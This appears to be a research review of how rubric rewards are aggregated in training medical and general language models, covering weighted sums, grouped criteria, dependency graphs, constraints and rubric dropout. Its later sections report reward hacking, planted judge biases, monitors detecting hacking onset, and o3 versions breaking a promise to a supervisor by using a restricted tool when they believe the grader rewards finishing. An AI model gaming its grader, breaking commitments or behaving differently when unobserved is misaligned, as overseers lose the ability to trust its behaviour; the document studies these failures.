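*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how a weighted sum affects medical answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps, with eight answers per question, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They then computed two scores on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with criteria for judging the replies. Coverage, the score researchers usually report, uses the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that the training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

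Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell in a model twice the size, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training to see when the drop happened, appropriateness fell about 20 points within the first 50 steps.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much as before. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the referral not be too wordy or indirect. In another case, the advice to call 911 came after 2,165 characters, so at least some of the damage comes from burying the right advice rather than omitting it.

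Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%, excluding ties and pairs where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

### What moved the score

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
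|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, all must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric, the researchers' own method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

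The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed the value of formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness didn't improve. Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped either, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall score, recovered 10.7. Both also raised coverage. On the larger model, implicit aggregation reached 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from implicit aggregation, which Gunjal and colleagues had already found to work better.

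Every model trained on a rubric reward still ended below the untrained model on appropriateness. Models with a strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model came closest, but they learned little. A milder penalty combined with ProRubric gave a better compromise, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. With the same penalty, the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage.

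Training the model to imitate example answers worked better than any of these rewards on the medical questions. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. Each example was the best of six answers by rubric score, so the score was good enough for choosing among six answers but not for 300 steps of optimisation. The examples may also have been better than anything Qwen3-4B would have written. However, imitation lowered the model's accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.2% to 59.5%.

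### How much the reweighting result proves

The researchers tried only one set of new weights, and it wasn't extreme. They labelled 13.5% of the criteria as critical. If all the criteria had started with equal weight and no criterion had two labels, tripling the critical ones would have raised their share of the positive weight to about 38%, so the other criteria together could still have outweighed them.

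*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists other ways to set weights: designers can choose them, learn them from preferences, base them on correlations between criteria, or change them during training. It also points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because a judge that gives graded scores may score good and bad answers further apart on one criterion than on another.

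Some of these methods have helped elsewhere. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare the importance of criteria two at a time, then calculated weights from the results. Training Qwen3-4B on general chat with these weights raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 42.1% to 46.4%, while training with equal weights raised it to 43.7%. AlpacaEval doesn't use the training rubrics, so this is good evidence that better weights can produce better answers. But because equal weights had already improved the model there, the new weights had no collapse to repair. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model may not know enough to rank criteria in fields such as healthcare.

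In *CompoWorld* (2026), giving more weight to criteria that the model often missed raised a trained agent's score from about 0.70 to 0.75. In medicine, the reweighting baseline in *RuACT* raised the HealthBench score only from 37.6 to 38.5. The HealthBench score resembles coverage, which also rose in the model that answered worse, so it can't show whether the answers became more appropriate.

### Why a grouped criterion pays less on its own

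Suppose the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and W is the total weight of the rubric. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / W

Raising pᵢ by a small amount therefore adds wᵢ/W times that amount, however good or bad the rest of the answer is. A reminder to drink water can add as much reward as a correct decision about emergency care, and is much easier to learn.

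Now put the criteria into groups. Group k has the combined weight of its members, W_k, and earns it only if all of them hold. If the criteria hold independently, the chance of that is the product of their probabilities, so raising pᵢ adds

(W_k / W) × (the product of the other probabilities in the group)

for each unit of increase. If the rest of the group seldom holds, this is close to zero.

For example, take a group with three criteria worth 1 point each, in a rubric worth 10. The model recommends emergency care in 10% of answers, lists warning signs in 50% and mentions drinking water in 20%. Raising the last figure to 100% would add 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the reward under the sum. In the group it adds

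0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.012

If the model already met the other two criteria 90% of the time, the same reminder would add 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. This calculation assumes the criteria are independent, but in practice a careful answer tends to meet several at once. Even so, an answer earns nothing for meeting a grouped criterion if it fails another in the same group.

No set of weights can reproduce a rule that rewards completing groups of criteria. Suppose criteria a and b form one group, c and d form another, and both groups are worth the same. An answer that meets a and b completes a group, so it should score higher than one that meets a and c. A weighted sum ranks them this way only if b weighs more than c. But an answer that meets c and d should also score higher than one that meets b and d, which requires c to weigh more than b. Both can't be true, so grouping criteria changes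 the form of the objective rather than just tuning it.

ProRubric uses a language model to sort each rubric into two to five groups before training. It then rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing. One rubric, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, had 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric turned them into four groups:

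| Group | Points | Fails if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | The answer treats the situation as not urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | It gives only harmless explanations |
| Tests to expect | 36 | It leaves out scans of both areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | It uses jargon without explaining it |

Points earned in one group can still make up for points lost in another. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency loses 59 points but can earn the other 174. The researchers attribute the remaining loss of appropriateness to this, since adding material for another group still earns points.

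Putting all the criteria in one group removes compensation entirely but makes the reward sparse. In a test of this, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets, so the model learned nothing from them. Appropriateness was about the same as with ProRubric, at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. Allowing partial credit within each group gave 36.3, close to the 36.8 for all-or-nothing credit. All-or-nothing scoring therefore doesn't seem essential, as long as the judge doesn't score every criterion separately.

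### Editing answers before training

The researchers also found a cheap way to see what a reward encourages. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, made one kind of edit at a time and scored the answers again. These are the average changes in reward, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, same words | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
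| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording a response shouldn't change its score, so changes of about a point may be noise. Under the weighted sum, a model could delete its most important advice, add one medical term and score about 6 points higher. A developer could find this out in an afternoon, before paying for any training.

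Grouping didn't fix the small penalty for leaving out the key advice. In the test, deleting that advice lowered the score by only 0.8 points, even when all the criteria in a group had to hold. One possible reason is that most of the groups had already failed, so the score had little room to fall.

The judge may also fail to notice that an answer doesn't meet a criterion. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82% of them, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini for 70%. If a judge gives credit for missing advice, raising the weight on that advice makes the error distort the score more. Fan and Yoon say that reweighting also can't fix a loosely worded criterion. If the criterion is "considers the patient's location" but the intended requirement is "asks for the patient's location",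 an answer that merely mentions regional differences will keep earning credit at any weight. Their own method adjusts weights, but it also makes the wording clearer and the judging stricter.

### Other subjects and other judges

Medicine was the worst of four subjects. To compare them, the researchers used four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, on 200 prompts per subject:

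| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested detail | Appropriateness after training on the sum | After ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The last two columns show the change from the untrained model. Writing improved under the plain sum, even though the writing rubrics rewarded unrequested detail almost as much as the medical ones did. The researchers can't explain this, so the editing test can reveal a bad incentive without predicting how much harm it will do.

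In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 lost points. Rewriting the criteria one at a time did no better. ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5. The science criteria often require a derivation rather than a mention, and each question had only seven or eight of them, compared with about 30 in the other subjects. Four subjects are too few to tell whether the subject or the type of rubric made the difference.

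Language models also did all the scoring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main judge, agreed with physicians almost as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.62 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but it was clearly worse on complex responses. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout: 33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the sum, 22.4 for the grouped criteria, 21.6 for implicit aggregation and 20.3 for ProRubric. Both judges scored the untrained model highest and the sum lowest, but GPT-5.6-luna's scores give no reason to prefer ProRubric to simpler grouping.

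### Compensation or missing criteria?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already seen a trained model do better on its rubric but worse on overall quality. They attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics from the same collection as the medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

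The first step was to separate this problem from judge error. Of the medical criteria that a weak judge newly marked as met, the share that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But even the model trained with the strong judge gave worse medical answers. The three stronger models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

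Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what they ask for. Criteria that reward an answer for including something had 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. It is easier to list facts that an answer should contain than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per setting, and suggest reweighting or adding negative criteria as further tests.

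*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a version of the second test. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They gave it as much weight as an average ProRubric group. Appropriateness rose under every kind of aggregation:

| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
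| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Judged as a whole | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Compensation and missing criteria both seem to explain part of the problem. Adding one more criterion to the sum recovered 8.2 points, but it should have made little difference if compensation were the whole problem. Changing the aggregation of the same criteria recovered about as much, which suggests that missing criteria weren't the whole problem either. However, the added criterion rewards nearly what the physicians' criteria check, so some of its benefit may come from training on something close to the test.

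Part of the benefit of grouping may also have come from the judge, which gave one verdict per group instead of scoring each criterion separately. In implicit aggregation, it could also mark an answer down for faults that weren't in the rubric. A cleaner test would score the criteria separately and multiply the verdicts in code. If that recovered as much as grouping did, the aggregation rule would be responsible. If it recovered nothing, the judge's wider view of the answer would be a better explanation.

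More extreme weights could test compensation directly. If each critical criterion outweighed all the non-critical ones combined, easy advice couldn't make up for missing a critical criterion, even in a summed score. If appropriateness still collapsed when the judge applied those criteria correctly, compensation couldn't be the main cause.

To test for missing criteria, people who haven't seen the physicians' list could write penalties for false claims, padding and buried advice. Physicians would then compare answers to new questions from a model trained on the plain sum with those penalties and from the untrained model, without knowing which was which. If the trained model did at least as well, missing criteria would be enough to explain the collapse. If it still did worse, and the same penalties worked once the criteria were grouped, the problem would be the weighted sum.

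## What else can be changed in a rubric reward?

ProRubric used groups to combine the same criteria differently, which recovered part of the loss that the weighted sum had caused in medicine. Developers have also tried linking criteria, setting limits on some qualities, hiding part of the rubric at each step and rewriting the criteria before training. Some of these methods change the form of the objective, while others keep the sum and improve what goes into it.

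### Making one criterion depend on another

A weighted sum gives an answer credit for advice on what to do while waiting for an ambulance, even if the answer never says to call one and the advice is therefore of little use. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GEAR that withholds most of this credit. Before training, a language model draws a graph of each rubric, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the criteria that depend on it.

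During training, the judge gives every criterion a score p between 0 and 1. If the criterion has one prerequisite, GEAR replaces p with

q = p × (q′ + (1 − q′)λ)

where q′ is the prerequisite's own adjusted score and λ is the share of credit that survives when the prerequisite fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without it. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each. The reward is then the usual weighted sum, with q in place of p.

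In the chest pain example, suppose all eight easier criteria (3 points each) depend strongly on the ambulance advice (10 points). A hard gate, which removes all credit when a prerequisite fails, is included for comparison:

| Rule | A: short, ambulance first | B: long, no ambulance | C: longer, ambulance near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| GEAR | 0.38 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
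| Hard gate | 0.38 | 0 | 1.00 |

GEAR changes the structure of the reward by making the reward for one criterion depend on another. This ranks A above B without new weights. Like reweighting, it can't rank A above C. That would require a criterion for getting to the point.

Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks, with three runs per setting. These are the average benchmark scores:

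| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with prerequisites written into each criterion | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Better wording alone achieved about half of the improvement. The arrows also had to be in the right places. On the medical benchmark, the real graph scored 62.9, while a graph with randomly rearranged arrows scored 55.8, slightly below the sum's 56.7.

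The hard gate did worse than the sum, probably because one mistake by the judge can remove credit for several criteria. In 300 human-labelled cases, the gate kept 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

The benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so these gains could hide the kind of decline that coverage hid in the medical experiments. A blind comparison of 250 pairs provides some evidence against this. People preferred GEAR's answers to the sum's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers seemed to fit the rubric, and no experts checked the facts.

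Gates make more sense when the checks are reliable. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the minimum of three yes-or-no checks, on format, length and diversity, so failing any one gives zero. If each check passes a good answer 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the answer passes all three 94% of the time. With ten checks that each pass a good answer 90% of the time, it would pass all ten only 35% of the time.

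### Limits on harm and on the reward itself

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model on a reward fitted to people's comparisons of answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) split this reward in two. People compared answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harm, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. One network learned a reward from the helpfulness comparisons. Another learned a cost from the harm comparisons and the safety labels, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The language model then maximised the reward subject to a limit on its average cost, with a Lagrange multiplier setting the penalty.

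Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

After three rounds of training, the share of answers to test prompts that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53% to about 2.5%, and the answers also became more helpful. We can't attribute all of the improvement to the constraint, because from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

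A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than the multiplier's. The grid was coarse, as Ubisoft's was, so a fixed weight between the tested values might have come closer to matching the multiplier.

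A limit on an average still permits some very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2025 successor, HC-RLHF, that instead aims to guarantee safety with high probability. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model writes. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets minimum scores for secondary qualities and addresses multipliers that keep swinging between two policies. It aims to make the final policy converge, not just the average over training.

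Developers can also limit how far training pushes an imperfect reward. Moskovitz and colleagues introduced this approach, called constrained RLHF, in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one learned reward. In this version, developers first maximise the reward without restriction and use a more trusted "gold" model to find the score above which the answers stop improving. They then train again, requiring the reward to reach that score while keeping the language model as close as possible to its starting point.

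This changes the objective from "as much reward as possible" to "enough reward". It requires a better measure to locate the turning point, which must come late enough for the model to learn something first. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the damage came near the start.

### Hiding part of the rubric

If the rubric never changes, a model that finds a shortcut for meeting a criterion can earn the same credit at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops a random share of the criteria at each step and scores the answers on the rest. All answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair.

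Dropout doesn't change the structure of the objective. If it drops each criterion with probability f, the average gap between two answers' point totals shrinks to (1 − f) times the full gap. In the chest pain example, B leads A by 8 points under the full sum and by 4 on average when half the criteria are dropped, so points from easy criteria can still make up for failing the ambulance criterion.

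The reliability of the signal changes. An answer that beats the others because of one heavily weighted criterion loses its lead whenever that criterion is missing, while an answer that is better in many ways usually keeps its lead. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored answers to questions from separate benchmarks. These are its scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

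| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given higher scores than using dropout and training to the end. But finding that point requires scoring with the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't afford frequent checks. Each setting had only one run, and the medical differences are small enough that luck could explain some of them.

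Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse in medicine than dropping none. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differed scored 27.0 late in training, also below the ordinary run.

Rubrics often contain criteria that overlap, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so improved scores from the stronger judge in both subjects at every model size.

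### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for loopholes in a rubric before a model trains on it. One language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another language model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria remain. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

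In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital, so the answer got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The revised rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a language model wrote directly and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, the figure fell to 71.7%, so concrete bad answers seem to matter.

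Better rubrics also led to a better model after training. Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the direct rubrics, and 24.3% after training with the revised ones.

This method improves the criteria but not the aggregation, since the reward is still the fraction of criteria met. Its test for a successful repair is also weak, because the bad answer only has to lose some marks. Suppose it attacks the chest pain rubric with answer C and adds a criterion for putting the ambulance first. With equal weights, C now meets nine criteria out of ten and A meets three, so the repair passes the method's test but C still wins easily. The new criterion does make it possible for A to win, because under the original points, A would beat C if putting the ambulance first were worth more than 21.

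Experts can also write better criteria by hand. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses 10 to 40 expert-written criteria per prompt, each covering a single requirement, and reports gains on benchmarks that other teams designed. Narrow criteria are easier to judge, but if the reward simply adds up their scores, they also give a model more small items to score points on.

### Learning the rubric, or doing without it

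A developer can fit a rubric's weights to people's preferences, for example with the Bradley–Terry model, but this is still tuning. If people prefer A to C, the weights of the seven extra criteria that C meets must add up to less than zero, so the fitted reward would penalise useful advice in other answers too. A negative weight on something people want is a sign that a criterion is missing.

Models can also learn to write the criteria. The *Rubric Armor* comparison included three models with 8 billion parameters that other teams had trained to write rubrics. Their accuracy was between 63.9% and 68.5%, below the 70.1% from prompting Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They did well on difficult chat questions but poorly on mathematics and safety, which suggests that their training didn't transfer well. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the underlying models differ.

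*CARE* (2026) revises criteria during training by comparing the model's answers with reference answers. In one case, a rubric specified the content of an answer to an Arabic question but not its language, so the revised criterion required the answer to use only Arabic. Updating criteria doesn't always help. In the same experiments, another method that revised rubrics during training scored 80.4 on InfoBench, an instruction-following test, while a fixed rubric scored 83.3. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) also lists shifts in the meaning of criteria as a threat to a rubric's reliability.

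Reference answers can replace the rubric reward altogether. Training a model to imitate them worked best in the medical experiments but hurt performance in science. The larger model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 42.9 to 31.0, whereas training on a weighted sum raised it to 49.8. Imitating good answers may teach a model what to write without teaching it the reasoning needed for new questions.

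### Planting a bias in the judge

All the methods that keep a judge depend on its verdicts, and a judge may favour things that no criterion mentions. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by planting the bias themselves. Their reward was

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the model began to pursue the bonus instead of the task.

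They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on two kinds of task. Six of the eight runs produced reward hacking, which began at these steps:

| Rewarded feature | Following instructions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | No hacking |

The model found a planted bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so learning the task initially worked against self-praise. The bias towards self-praise took hold later than the bias towards blessings but did more damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, 43.2 with the bias towards blessings and 36.1 with the bias towards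 self-praise.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to find where hacking starts. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the planted bonus. When it compared early answers with late ones, its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Monitors that read each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

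### Learning to please the grader

Even with a flawless rubric and an accurate judge, no aggregation rule can distinguish a model that tries to give patients good advice from one that tries to write whatever it expects the judge to reward. If the judge rewards good advice, both models write the same answers and receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first. They may behave differently once the judge is absent or makes a mistake.

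Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and other documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards one behaviour while the developer wants the opposite, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. If a behaviour is more common in the copy trained to believe the grader rewards it, the model is following the grader. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would be less reliable, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

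They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
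|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest otherwise. A developer who tested it only with a grader that rewards honesty would have seen an improvement.

The model's tendency to side with the grader also rose over training across 14 coding tests, while its preferences between other authorities changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), adds a test on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Its behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points on average when it believed that the grader favoured a coding style, and by 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

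These experiments didn't compare rubric rewards, so they can't show whether some scoring rules encourage reward-seeking more than others. Closing loopholes still helps, because a model that follows its grader behaves better under a better grader. But training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model what its current grader rewards.

### What carries over from robots and games

A missing term causes the same trouble in a rubric as in a robot's reward. No weight kept the delivery robot away from people at work, and neither a graph nor a gate could rank the concise chest pain answer first. Training the final agent for longer than the test agents is also risky with a rubric. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240, so a developer who had tested the reward for only 240 steps would have missed the later decline.

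Constraints carry over less completely from robots to language models. Kim and colleagues limited a robot's joint speeds, which sensors measured. Safe RLHF limits the output of a learned cost model, which in the third round classified only 86% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. A language model can meet that limit by writing answers that the cost model misclassifies as safe. Some robots' rewards have the same weakness, as with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object, so the important difference is whether a sensor or program measures the quantity directly or a fallible judge estimates it.

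A language model can already write reasonable answers before this training begins, so unlike an untrained robot that moves at random, it has behaviour worth staying close to. Developers can therefore limit how far the model moves from its starting point, as constrained RLHF does.

Testing is harder, though, because a language model can act on beliefs about who is grading it and what they want. It may behave well in a test and differently when it believes nobody is grading, whereas the CoastRunners boat would have circled its lagoon whether or not anyone was checking.
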